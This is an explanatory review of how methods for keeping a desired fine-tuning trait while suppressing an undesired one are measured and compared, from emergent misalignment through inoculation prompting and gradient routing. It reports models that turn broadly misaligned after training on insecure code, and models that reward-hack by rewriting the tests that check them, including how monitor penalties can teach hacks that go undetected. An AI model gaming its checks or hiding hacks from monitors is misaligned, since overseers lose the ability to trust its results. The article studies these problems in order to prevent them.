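# Retaining desired behaviour while suppressing undesired behaviour in trained models: how methods are measured and compared

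## What it means to keep one behaviour and remove another

Language models learn more from their training data than their developers intend. A model trained on example answers learns facts and skills, but also a tone, a format and sometimes a habit the developer doesn't want. Selective generalisation is the attempt to train a model so that it carries a wanted behaviour from the examples into new situations without also carrying over an unwanted behaviour from the same examples.

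Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, built a simple case. They took 5,000 requests from a public collection of instructions and used a language model to rewrite every answer in French and in capital letters. The developer wants the French, which is the desired trait, but not the capitals, which are the undesired trait. The two traits, together with a particular model and data set, make up one setup. Every example shows both traits, so nothing in the examples indicates which one matters, and ordinary training teaches both. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, saw this happen in a similar case, where a model trained on short maths problems with answers in capitalised Spanish went on to write capitalised Spanish in reply to unrelated chat requests.

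Training raises the probability of some answers and lowers that of others. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that, for any trait visible in an answer's text, each training step changes the trait's average level by exactly the covariance between the trait and the factor by which the step multiplies each answer's probability. A trait's average level therefore rises even if the trait is merely correlated with the favoured answers.

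### Training and testing

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a trained model on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. At each step through an example answer, the procedure checks how probable the model made the next token (a word or piece of a word), then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more probable. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment.

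Many experiments in this field leave the original weights unchanged and train a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. The original model multiplies by a weight matrix W, and the adapted model multiplies by W + BA (up to a scaling factor), where B and A are thin matrices learned in training. In a model whose internal vectors have 5,120 entries, a full square matrix holds about 26 million numbers, while an adapter for that matrix of rank 32, the size Riché and colleagues use, holds about 330,000. Researchers can also remove an adapter after training, and some of the methods under comparison depend on this.

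The test prompts come from a different source than the training data, because the aim is to see which behaviours spread beyond it. For the French case, Riché and colleagues used 200 messages that real users had sent to ChatGPT. If a model wrote French only in reply to prompts resembling its training examples, the developer would count that as a failure.

The answers then need scores. A short program can count capital letters, but an LLM judge usually scores hostility, flattery or bad advice. The judge is a second language model that receives the question and the answer and returns a number. Its prompt can be very plain, like the one reproduced in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which sets a scale from 0 ("completely misaligned with human values") to 100. Riché and colleagues let their judge produce a single token and average the integers from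 0 to 100, weighting each by the probability the judge gives it. Probabilities of 0.6 on 80 and 0.4 on 90, for example, give a score of 84. This works only if the judge's vocabulary has a single token for each number. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) checked a different judge and found that it wrote numbers digit by digit, so the same calculation would have recorded a score of 85 as 8.

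Judges agree fairly well with people, but not always with each other. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that, in a blinded check of 320 answers, the judge caught about 85% of those that human raters had marked as misaligned and wrongly flagged about 1% of the rest, so it undercounted misaligned answers in that study. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compares two judges on the same answers. One put 81% of its scores at the very ends of the scale and the other put 39% there, and the rank correlation between them was 0.60. Raw scores from different judges are therefore hard to compare. Comparisons between methods are more reliable when the same judge scores them all.

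### Emergent misalignment

Interest in the problem grew after Jan Betley and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment* in 2025. They fine-tuned models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on about 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained undisclosed security holes. The models then misbehaved in conversations with no code in them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about factual questions and dangerous medical advice among the behaviours. Emergent misalignment is the name for this spread from narrow harmful examples to broad harmful behaviour. In a control, the researchers presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, and the broad effect largely disappeared on the same questions. This suggests that the models had generalised from the apparent intent behind the code rather than from the code itself.

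This became pressing because the unwanted behaviour need not appear in the training data. A developer could filter out text in capital letters, but would find no praise for dictators in a file of Python functions, even if training on that file leads a model to produce it. Some of the data sets that produce this effect do not even look harmful. Tan and colleagues got it from answers expressing odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, point to companies that let customers fine-tune a model through an online service. A customer can cause the effect unintentionally, and the company cannot simply refuse to train the model, because its service is to train models on customers' tasks.

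### During training or afterwards

In selective generalisation, which Tan and colleagues call selective learning, developers change the prompts, the data, the training objective or the model's internal activations during training so that the model learns only the desired trait. In unlearning, they change a model that has already been trained so that it loses some knowledge or behaviour, such as detailed knowledge of dangerous chemistry, and keeps the rest.

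The difference affects how a method can fail. In the French case, the model is acquiring the desired trait for the first time, and a method fails if the model does not learn French. In unlearning, the model already has every behaviour worth keeping, which is far more than one trait, and a method fails if it damages any of them. Kaczér and colleagues argue for acting during training, because a later repair means a broadly misaligned model existed in the first place. Later repair has also hidden behaviour instead of removing it, as Dubiński and colleagues found with models they had retrained on harmless conversations. But a developer who discovers a problem after training may have no other option short of starting again.

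Retention and suppression should be reported together. Retention is how much of the desired trait the model shows after the method is applied. Suppression is how much less of the undesired trait it shows than after ordinary training. For example, if ordinary training raises the share of answers in capitals from zero to 90%, and a method holds it to 30%, the method has suppressed two thirds of the trait. Whether the method is any good also depends on how much of the desired trait, answering in French, the model retains.

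### Why one number misleads

Suppressing undesired behaviour is easy if desired behaviour doesn't matter. Riché and colleagues note that a learning rate of zero completely prevents emergent misalignment, and every other unwanted behaviour, because the model learns nothing. Some serious proposals are milder versions of this. Kaczér and colleagues tested a penalty for departing from the model's original output probabilities. On a data set of bad legal advice, the penalty cut the rate of broadly misaligned answers from 25.3% to 2.2%. They then used the same penalty while teaching a model arithmetic in which the symbols had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached between 30% and 38% correct on the three swapped versions, while the penalised model scored 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as before training.

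The penalty did no such damage in a test of Faroese question answering, where the penalised model did slightly better than the ordinary one. It may hurt mainly when a task contradicts what the model already knows, and it is unclear how many real tasks do. A table of misalignment rates would not have shown the problem in either case.

Riché and colleagues raise a subtler objection to studies that report both axes. Many experiments on emergent misalignment treat the narrow behaviour, such as giving bad medical advice, as the thing to retain and the broad misbehaviour as the thing to suppress. A method that stops the model from generalising at all then scores well on both. Kaczér and colleagues use this design, and count it in a method's favour if the model still learns the narrow harmful task. French and capitals are a harder test, because both traits spread to new prompts under ordinary training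 and the method has to stop one from spreading without stopping the other. Riché and colleagues think that developers rarely want to block all generalisation. That seems right for developers of general assistants, but less obviously so for companies selling customised models that will each do only one job.

A model can also score well because it is broken. If it produces only lower-case gibberish, it uses no capitals, and if it can no longer form an argument, it won't argue for anything harmful. Nadaf took an ordinary model and added to its internal activations, at increasing strength, a direction associated with a reckless speaker. At one strength, 98.1% of the answers were coherent and 45.4% were misaligned. At the next, only 4.7% were coherent and the misalignment rate fell to about 5%. The lower rate did not show that the model had recovered, since 87.4% of the few coherent answers were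 misaligned.

The usual safeguard is to have the judge also score coherence, meaning whether the answer makes sense as a reply to the question. Under the most common rule, an answer counts as misaligned only if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50. Without the coherence condition, the error would go the other way, and word salad would often be counted as misaligned because judges tend to give it a low alignment score too. Even with the condition, the rate depends on the denominator. Nadaf divides by all answers, while Riché and colleagues divide by the coherent ones. The broken model above would have a rate near 5% by the first method and near 87% by the second. Coherence therefore has to be reported next to the rate, preferably as an average, because the share of answers above 50 would not change if every answer's score fell from 95 to 60.

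Refusal causes a similar problem, because a model that declines every request produces no abuse and no false claims. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) therefore define emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behaviour that is caused by fine-tuning, appears on prompts and in content outside the training domain, and reflects a real change in behaviour rather than a loss of capability. Their benchmark measures general ability, coherence and refusals alongside eight kinds of misbehaviour. They count a refusal as a good answer for dangerous content but leave refusals out when measuring hallucination, since a refusal contains nothing to check against the facts. *Sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user's false claim, needs even more care. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* points out that it is not enough for a model to stop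 agreeing, because the developer wants it to reject the claim and give the correct answer.

### What a comparison has to settle

Anyone who claims one method is better than another has to decide what to measure, how to combine the measurements of retention and suppression, how to pool results from different setups, and how confident to be in the conclusion.

The choice of test questions alone can change a result several-fold. Betley and colleagues' insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. On the eight questions, the rate rose to 65% when prompts included cues from the coding examples. Results can also depend on where the threshold is set. More than four fifths of the alignment scores that Nadaf's judge gave one misaligned model were either 20, just below the threshold, or 30, exactly on it. Irrelevant features of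 the data can also look like an effect of the method. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes misaligned models that a handful of good examples seemed to fix almost at once, but most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers evened out the length of the answers. And if the training prompts contain a fixed phrase that the test prompts lack, a trait can become tied to that phrase. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, warn that a low score at test time may then come from the change of prompt rather than from real suppression.

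Combining the two axes into one score requires a judgement about how much each matters. Suppose one method keeps 90% of the French and leaves 50% of the capitals, while another keeps 60% of the French and leaves 10% of the capitals. Riché and colleagues subtract the second figure from the first when they choose the best variant of a competing method. By that measure the first method scores 0.4 and the second 0.5, so the stronger suppressor ranks higher. If French counts twice as much, the scores become 1.3 and 1.1, and the order reverses. Researchers can postpone the judgement by plotting both axes and identifying the results that no other result improves on along one axis without doing worse on the other, but a developer who has to pick one method will eventually have to decide.

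Results are hard to average across setups because some scores can move much further than others. The share of answers in capital letters can go from almost none to almost all, while the rate of emergent misalignment often stays below 30% even when nobody tries to prevent it, so a plain average would mostly reflect the capital-letter results. Researchers usually rescale scores within each setup before averaging. An average can still hide differences between models. For example, Domingues and colleagues found that fine-tuned models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could differ sharply in which kinds of misbehaviour made up that rate.

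Chance affects every stage, from the order of the training examples to the sampling of each answer. Researchers can measure its effect by repeating a training run with a different seed, the number that fixes this randomness, but repetition takes a lot of computing and many studies skip it. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned each model once on each data set, and most of the scores in Kaczér and colleagues' comparison come from single runs. Riché and colleagues computed uncertainty intervals across their nine setups, but the intervals were too wide to show how large their own method's advantage is.

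## The training methods being compared

Ordinary fine-tuning lowers the task loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each token of an example answer, averaged over the answer. The gradient has one entry per trainable weight and points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so each training step moves the weights the opposite way. The methods below change the data used to compute this loss, add a term to it, alter the model's internal activations during training, or restrict which weights the gradient can update.

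Several of the methods rely on the fact that training barely changes a model that already predicts the answer. A model computes each token's probability from a raw score. The gradient on the correct token's score has size 0.99 when the model gives that token a probability of 0.01, and 0.1 when the probability is 0.9.

### Methods that add data

The simplest method mixes examples of good behaviour, usually called alignment data, into the task data. A weighted version keeps the two losses apart:

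L = L_task + λ · L_align

Here L_align is the ordinary loss on the alignment examples. Changing λ, or the share of alignment examples in the mix, moves this method along the trade-off. Kaczér and colleagues vary that share from 1% to 50%, drawing harmless requests and answers from the public WildGuardMix collection. They reason that emergent misalignment occurs when a bad persona fits the training data best. Ordinary helpful answers fit that persona poorly, so a model that has to fit both data sets does better by learning the task without adopting the persona. Because the task examples keep their full effect, the method might spare the desired trait.

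Kaczér and colleagues also choose the alignment examples deliberately. They compute each candidate answer's average loss under several models that they have misaligned on purpose, and its loss under the aligned model, and rank the candidates by

s = (L_mis − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

An answer with a loss of 1.5 under the misaligned models and 1.0 under the aligned one scores about 0.5. The small constant ε stops answers with a loss near zero from reaching the top of the ranking by chance. Many refusals also rank near the top, because misaligned models often fail to refuse. The researchers therefore drop any answer with a word such as "sorry" or "cannot" near its start. The misaligned models are trained on other harmful data sets, since a developer would not have a model already trained on a customer's new data.

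Mixing needs clean examples, but these can discourage the desired behaviour too. If the training data are French answers in capitals and the developer wants to keep only the French, alignment data in lower-case English would discourage French as much as capitals. Lower-case French would be ideal, but a developer with plenty of it could train on that alone. The method therefore makes most sense when clean data are scarce or cover only part of the task. Even then, the model may learn the good behaviour only for prompts that resemble the alignment examples.

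The KL penalty uses extra data differently. It compares the fine-tuned model with the original, or base, model and charges for any difference:

L = L_task + β · KL(p_new ‖ p_base)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. At each position in the text, it is the sum of p_new · log(p_new / p_base) over all possible next tokens. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. If the base model splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.37. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. The method needs text to compare the models on and an extra pass through the base model. With a LoRA adapter, the developer only has to switch the adapter off for the extra pass.

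The penalty can be computed on the task data or on unrelated text, called anchor data. Kaczér and colleagues use the task data, so the penalty opposes the task loss on the same tokens, which helps explain why their penalised models could not learn arithmetic with swapped symbols. Riché and colleagues use 1,000 examples from No Robots, a general collection of instructions and answers that shows neither trait, and try β at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. With anchor data, the model can change its answers to task prompts freely and is penalised only when the change spreads to other prompts. This should preserve a desired trait that does not affect ordinary conversation, such as better arithmetic. But the penalty does not distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones, so it discourages answering anchor prompts in French as well as in capitals, since both depart from the base model.

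The KL penalty is closely related to mixing. If the base model writes the alignment answers, training on them has, on average, the same gradient as a KL penalty with the two models in the opposite order, KL(p_base ‖ p_new). Kaczér and colleagues include this variant of mixing, with the base model writing new answers to the WildGuardMix prompts.

Gradient projection also needs alignment data, but it edits the training step and leaves the loss alone. At each step the procedure computes the gradient g on the task data and the gradient a on the alignment data, then subtracts from g its component along a:

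g′ = g − (g·a / ‖a‖²) a

In a model with two weights, take g = (3, −1) and a = (0, 2). Then g·a is −2 and ‖a‖² is 4, so g′ is (3, 0). A step using g would change the second weight in the direction that raises the alignment loss. A step using g′ changes only the first weight, so the alignment loss stays almost unchanged if the step is small enough. In practice the protection is weaker, because Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales the step for each weight separately, which changes its direction.

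The plain version has no setting to adjust. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) adds one, ρ. Its method projects only when g·a is negative, meaning the task step would do harm, and then trains on g′ + ρa. Weighted mixing with λ = ρ would add the same ρa term, so this method differs from mixing by removing the conflicting part of g.

Projection could preserve desired behaviour if that behaviour depends on only a few directions in weight space. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) argues that safety gradients occupy a small subspace while task updates spread over a much wider one, so removing the overlap should have little effect on task learning. Projection also requires an accurate estimate of the safety direction at every step, but a small batch of alignment examples covers only the behaviour it contains.

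These comparisons include four other methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adds a loss on pairs of answers, which falls as the fine-tuned model's preference for the better answer grows relative to the original model's. The representation constraint penalises the squared distance between the fine-tuned and original models' internal activations on the same text. Kaczér and colleagues measure this distance at every fifth layer. Safe LoRA modifies the trained adapter using an "alignment plane", the difference between a model's weights before and after its alignment training. O-LoRA trains separate adapters on the alignment data and the task data and penalises overlap between the directions they use.

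### Methods that supply the undesired trait

Unlike adding extra data, which a developer can do without knowing exactly what might go wrong, the next methods require the developer to name the undesired trait, because they produce it on purpose during training. For example, the training answers might be in French and in capitals when the developer wants only the French. If a temporary intervention already makes the model write in capitals, the model predicts the capitals in the training answers, and the gradient does little to teach them. The model does not yet predict the French, so the weights learn it. The developer then removes the intervention.

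Inoculation prompting adds a temporary instruction to the training prompts. Each training example is a pair (x, y) of prompt and answer. The developer replaces x with x′, which is x plus a request for the undesired trait, and leaves y unchanged. For the French case, Riché and colleagues use "You write every response in ALL CAPS." The developer then trains the model as usual on the pairs (x′, y) and removes the request at deployment. Tan and colleagues put the request in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), who developed the same idea separately and also called their paper *Inoculation Prompting*, put it in the user's message.

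Wichers and colleagues sketch a simple model of when this works. For any trait, it predicts

T_after − T_before = k · (T* − T_prompted)

T_before and T_after measure how strongly the model shows the trait under a neutral prompt, before and after inoculated training. T_prompted measures how strongly the untrained model shows it with the inoculation prompt. T* is the level that full training on these answers would produce, and k is the share of the learned change that carries over from the inoculation prompt to a neutral one.

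Suppose the original model never writes in capitals or in French, the training answers would bring both rates to 0.9, and k is 1. A prompt that already elicits capitals at a rate of 0.8 leaves a predicted rise of 0.1, while a weaker prompt that elicits them at 0.3 leaves a rise of 0.6. Neither prompt elicits French, so French rises by the full 0.9. If k is 0.5, French reaches only 0.45 under a neutral prompt, because the model has learned half of the behaviour as something to do only when the instruction is present. This effect, called conditionalisation, weakens the desired trait along with the undesired one. Wichers and colleagues present the formula as a rough approximation, and k may differ between traits.

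The main setting to choose is therefore the prompt. Wichers and colleagues recommend trying several candidates on the untrained model and picking the one that elicits the undesired trait most strongly, which takes far less compute than a training run for each. Riché and colleagues did this for emergent misalignment, generating ten rewordings of "You are a malicious, evil assistant" and keeping the one that elicited the most misbehaviour. The formula is also a reason to check that the prompt does not elicit the desired trait. For example, playful answers also tend to be warm, so asking for playfulness would leave the model with less warmth to learn.

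Inoculation prompting needs no clean data and no change to the training code, but the model has to be able and willing to do what the prompt asks. To add the prompt only to examples that show the undesired trait, the developer also has to know which ones they are. For example, Tan and colleagues add a request for Spanish to only the Spanish half of a mixed Spanish and French data set. Among the variants, *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) varies the prompts on the clean examples, and *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses a specially learned token.

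Preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, supplies the trait through the model's activations. Each layer of a language model reads a vector of numbers for every token, adds its own contribution and passes the result on. This running vector is the residual stream. Preventative steering adds a fixed vector to it at one layer throughout training:

h ← h + αv

h is the residual stream, v is a direction that produces the undesired trait, and α sets the strength. The developer stops adding v at deployment.

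To find v, the researchers compare the model's activations when it shows the trait with its activations when it does not. In Riché and colleagues' version, a language model writes 50 questions and five pairs of system prompts. In each pair, one prompt asks for the trait and the other for its opposite. The model being trained answers each question ten times under each prompt. A judge keeps only the pairs of answers in which both are coherent and only the answer to the prompt asking for the trait shows it. The researchers average the activations over each set of answers, subtract one average from the other, and average the differences across the five prompt pairs.

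The strength α has the same role as the wording in inoculation prompting. If α is too small, v supplies too little of the trait, and training still builds the rest into the weights. If α is too large, v may distort the model so much during training that what it learns transfers poorly once v is removed. Riché and colleagues try values of 1 and 5. The method should preserve French to the extent that v contains no French. Because both sets of answers come from the same questions and differ mainly in the trait, most other features should cancel in the subtraction.

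Steering still depends on prompts to find the vector. When a model rarely shows the trait on request, few pairs of answers pass the judge's filter. In that case, Riché and colleagues keep the pairs with the largest gap in trait score, even if neither answer shows the trait clearly, so that the method can produce a vector.

Inoculation adapters remove the need for prompting. Riché and colleagues train and use them in three steps:

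1. Train a LoRA adapter on examples that show only the undesired trait. For capitals, they use 5,000 answers in capital letters, to prompts from a different collection than the task data.
2. Freeze that adapter, attach it to the model, and train a new task adapter on the data that show both traits.
3. Discard the first adapter and deploy the model with the task adapter alone.

In the second step, each adapted weight matrix acts as W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ (omitting scaling factors). The frozen pair B₁A₁ supplies the capitals, and only B₂A₂ can change. The deployed matrix is W + B₂A₂. The method needs a data set that shows the undesired trait, and the trait must be one that training can instil. It can therefore handle behaviour that a model refuses to produce, or a skill it does not yet have, such as writing in an unfamiliar cipher.

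The first data set should teach only the trait, because the frozen adapter supplies everything it learned from that data. A base model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions, would learn to follow them from the same examples that teach it to flatter. Riché and colleagues therefore first train a temporary instruction-following adapter and keep it attached while they train the inoculation adapter, so that the inoculation adapter has only flattery left to learn.

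The plain inoculation adapter acts at full strength on every token, including tokens where it may hinder learning the desired trait. The gated inoculation adapter (GIA) learns where to turn it down. For the vector x at each token, a gate computes

g(x) = σ(Vx + b)

where σ squashes each entry to between 0 and 1, and V and b are trainable. A rank-32 adapter works through 32 intermediate numbers, A₁x, and the gate scales each one separately, so the frozen adapter contributes

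B₁(g(x) ⊙ A₁x)

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. All gates start half open. They learn 30 times as fast as the task adapter, so that they can settle before it has learned much. The ordinary task loss trains them, which means they should close where the frozen adapter makes the training answers harder to predict.

The complementary-gated inoculation adapter (CGIA) gives every adapted matrix its own gate and uses the gate on both adapters:

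B₁(g(x) ⊙ A₁x) + B₂((1 − g(x)) ⊙ A₂x)

During training, the task adapter is weaker where the inoculation adapter is stronger. The gates are removed at deployment, so the task adapter then runs at full strength even where it contributed only a fraction during training. That should favour the desired trait, but it would also amplify any of the undesired trait that the task adapter picked up. This family has no single numerical setting for adjusting the trade-off, so in practice a developer adjusts it by choosing among the three variants.

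### Methods that block or isolate the undesired trait

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), from Helena Casademunt and colleagues (2025), does the opposite of steering. It removes the undesired trait's directions from the residual stream while the model trains:

h ← h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length one that represent the trait, and QQᵀh is the part of h that lies along them. If h is (3, 4) and the only unwanted direction is (0, 1), removing that part leaves (3, 0). The operation applies to the gradient as well as the activations, so the adapter learns to do the task without those directions. The directions are available again at deployment, but the adapter has not learned to use them.

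The original method finds the directions by comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning on the task data, which show both traits. Some of the differences would therefore stand for French, and a person or another model has to pick out the ones that stand for capitals. Riché and colleagues instead compare the model with and without an inoculation adapter, which carries only the undesired trait. They take five of the main directions of difference at each of three layers as candidates. An LLM judge reads the passages that activate each candidate most and rates from 0 to 100 how well they match a written description of the trait. The researchers remove the candidates that score at least 70.

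The number of directions and the judge's threshold control how much CAFT blocks. The method needs activations that reveal the trait and some way to interpret them. It should spare the desired trait if the two traits use different directions, which seems plausible for French and capitals but less so for playfulness and warmth. Unlike inoculation methods, CAFT does not reduce the gradient's push towards the undesired trait. The training answers are still in capitals, which surprise the model as much as before, so it may learn to produce them through the remaining directions.

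Gradient routing lets the model learn the undesired trait, but only in a part of the network that the developer later deletes. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute a gradient, works backwards through the network from the loss. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply the gradient along each connection by a number that depends on the training example:

∂̃L/∂v = Σ α(v,u) · ∂̃L/∂u · ∂u/∂v

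The sum runs over every part u of the network that takes input directly from part v, and the tilde marks the altered gradient. When every α is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. Setting an α to 0 for an example stops that example from updating earlier parts of the network through that connection. Only the backward calculation changes, so the model's output on the example stays the same.

Cloud and colleagues use a procedure called expand, route, ablate. They add new neurons to some layers, then train the whole model, routing the unwanted examples so that they mainly update the new neurons. Finally, they delete those neurons and train briefly on clean data to repair the damage. In one of their demonstrations, the unwanted examples are children's stories that mention forests, trees or woodlands.

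The method needs labels that separate unwanted examples from the rest, or a classifier that supplies them. With perfect labels, a developer could filter out the unwanted examples. Routing is meant for the more usual case, where labels are incomplete. Cloud and colleagues describe an effect they call absorption. Once the new neurons have learned a feature from the labelled examples, unlabelled examples of the same kind also activate those neurons and continue the learning there. With filtering, any unwanted example that is missed updates the whole network. The desired trait should survive routing because clean examples still update the part of the model that remains.

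Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) adapt this to existing models with a method called GRAFT, described in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. Their main setting is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at each prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. Models often find ways to score well without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. In one of the paper's environments, the model should solve an arithmetic puzzle but can rewrite the test that checks its solution.

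A monitor can flag some of these hacks, and a developer could penalise the flagged attempts. Hacks that the monitor misses then become the best way to earn the score, so the penalty can teach the model to hack undetectably. GRAFT uses the monitor only to decide which weights to update. It adds two adapters, called retain and forget, each made of new neurons in every layer. Both are active while the model makes its attempts. An unflagged attempt updates both adapters. A flagged attempt updates only the forget adapter, with a doubled gradient:

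g_retain = (1/N) ∇[loss(unflagged) + 0 · loss(flagged) + loss(anchor)]

g_forget = (1/N) ∇[loss(unflagged) + 2 · loss(flagged)]

N is the number of attempts in the batch. The doubling keeps the total push towards flagged behaviour about the same as it would be without routing. Otherwise the model would learn the flagged hacks more slowly, and the monitor would indirectly act as a penalty. The anchor term comes from extra attempts made with only the retain adapter active, which is how the model runs after the developer deletes the forget adapter. Ideally these attempts happen in an environment where hacking is impossible.

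Two details of ordinary training would undermine this scheme. First, reinforcement learning of this type compares each attempt's reward with the average of its group. Suppose two flagged attempts earn 1 each and two unflagged ones earn 0 and 1. The group average is 0.75, so the unflagged attempts score −0.75 and +0.25, and the retain adapter's updates mostly discourage what it has just done. GRAFT averages only the unflagged rewards, which gives −0.5 and +0.5. Second, Adam again interferes, because it divides each weight's step by a running estimate of its usual gradient size, which would cancel much of the effect of the 0 and the 2. GRAFT computes that estimate from the gradients before routing.

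Ward and colleagues also chose new neurons over LoRA adapters because separate neurons have their own inputs and outputs, which lets the two adapters specialise. Two LoRA adapters on the same matrix add up to a single change in that matrix. In the limiting case where each could represent any change, every unflagged attempt would update both identically, and they would learn the same behaviour.

GRAFT has to stop the retain adapter from learning the hacks that the monitor misses, and Ward and colleagues suggest three ways it could do so. First, if the model already earns full reward through detectable hacks, it gets no extra reward from exploring others. Second, if the forget adapter also makes undetected hacks likely, they are no longer surprising and the retain adapter learns little from them, as with an inoculation adapter trained during the same run. Third, the forget adapter may absorb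 the update. They describe their evidence for the last two as limited. The first cannot apply when the model trains on a fixed set of examples instead of its own attempts, as in the version of GRAFT they use for ordinary fine-tuning.

GRAFT can also weaken the desired trait. Unflagged attempts update both adapters, so the forget adapter may learn some useful skill, which is lost when that adapter is removed. If the model comes to hack on every attempt, it never produces the wanted behaviour and training has nothing to reinforce. Developers can guard against this by making the anchor attempts in the original environment, with a penalty for flagged hacks. Changing the share of such attempts then moves GRAFT along the trade-off. If every attempt is an anchor attempt, the method reduces to ordinary training with a penalty, including its incentive to hack where the monitor cannot detect it.

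## Trade-off curves and Pareto frontiers

Most of these methods have a strength setting that trades one trait against the other, so a single method can produce many results in the same setup. The tools for comparing these results come from multi-objective optimisation, the study of problems whose goals conflict.

### Dominance

Each trained model is a point with two coordinates, retention and suppression, both scaled from 0 to 1. Ordinary training is at (1, 0), and the untrained model is at (0, 1) because it shows neither the desired nor the undesired behaviour. A perfect method would reach (1, 1).

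One result dominates another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on at least one. A model at (0.8, 0.7) dominates one at (0.8, 0.6), but models at (0.8, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.8) do not dominate each other. The Pareto frontier is the set of results that no other result dominates. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) also defines strong dominance, which requires a result to be better on every axis.

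If the two axes cover everything a developer cares about, the developer has no reason to pick a dominated model, however they weigh the two traits.

The best corner of these plots varies between papers, so readers have to check the axes first. Riché and colleagues put the desired trait on the horizontal axis and the remaining undesired trait on the vertical one, so lower right is best. *RepSelect*, an unlearning study by Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), plots damage to the model's other abilities against the probability it still gives to the unwanted answers, so lower left is best. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025), which summarises each curve by the area under it, upper left is best. On a plot of retention against suppression, upper right is best.

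### Tracing a curve

Researchers trace a method's curve by retraining the model with the method set to several strengths, and each run gives one point. With the KL penalty, for example, they could raise β from a value that hardly changes ordinary training to one at which the model hardly learns.

The range and spacing of the values matter. In *Forget What Comes Next*, Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) compared seven unlearning methods. They widened each method's range until it ran from settings that barely altered the original model to settings that reached the target level of forgetting, then added values wherever a small change in a setting sharply changed the results. The search covered about 2,400 settings and took roughly 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors.

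Some curves cost much less. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, average the model's weights before and after unlearning:

θ_mix = (1 − α) θ_before + α θ_after

Setting α = 0 gives the original model and α = 1 gives the unlearned one. They found that the scores changed smoothly with α, while changes to the training settings often had abrupt effects. Sondej and colleagues compute a single weight update, store it and apply it at several strengths. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) varies mixture coefficients to trade helpfulness against verbosity. Its baseline, which trains on mixed data, gives one point on the trade-off curve per training run.

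A developer can scale down a LoRA adapter by multiplying BA by a number between 0 and 1. Doing this to the adapter from ordinary training weakens both the desired and the undesired behaviour, which gives a baseline curve with almost no extra compute. A method that doesn't beat this curve gives the developer no better trade-off than scaling does.

Methods without a strength setting give only isolated points: one for plain gradient projection, and three for the three variants of the inoculation adapter.

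### Fair comparisons

Comparing a single point with a curve can unfairly favour either method. Suppose method P has no strength setting and scores (0.7, 0.7), while method Q scores (0.9, 0.4) at its default strength. Neither dominates the other. If Q's developers then try ten strengths and one of them gives (0.75, 0.72), Q dominates P, although neither method has changed. P might have improved as much if its developers had tried ten learning rates. A fairer comparison gives both methods the same number of attempts, then compares P with the point on Q's curve that has the same level of suppression.

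Choosing one setting from a curve also loses information. Riché and colleagues kept only the KL strength with the largest gap between the two traits, so their comparison would omit a strength that suppressed more but retained less, even if it was on the frontier. Shkabrii and colleagues plot whole frontiers because the rule for picking one setting can change which method looks best.

Riché and colleagues consider their comparison conservative towards their own method. In the four emergent misalignment setups, inoculation prompting and preventative steering each used the best of three prompts, one of which was itself the best of ten rewordings, while the plain inoculation adapter was the first version they tried. This reasoning is fair for the plain adapter but less so for the adapter family, which has more chances of reaching the frontier because it has three points on the plot and each baseline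 has one.

The usual remedy is to give every method an equal tuning budget. On one of their benchmarks, Shkabrii and colleagues gave every method nine training runs. Most methods used these to combine three learning rates with three values of one other setting, while the simplest method, which has only a learning rate, tried nine learning rates. Sondej and colleagues gave each method 30 trials of an automatic search. An equal number of runs still favours methods with few settings, because nine runs cover one setting more densely than they cover two. It also doesn't account for some methods needing much more computing per run.

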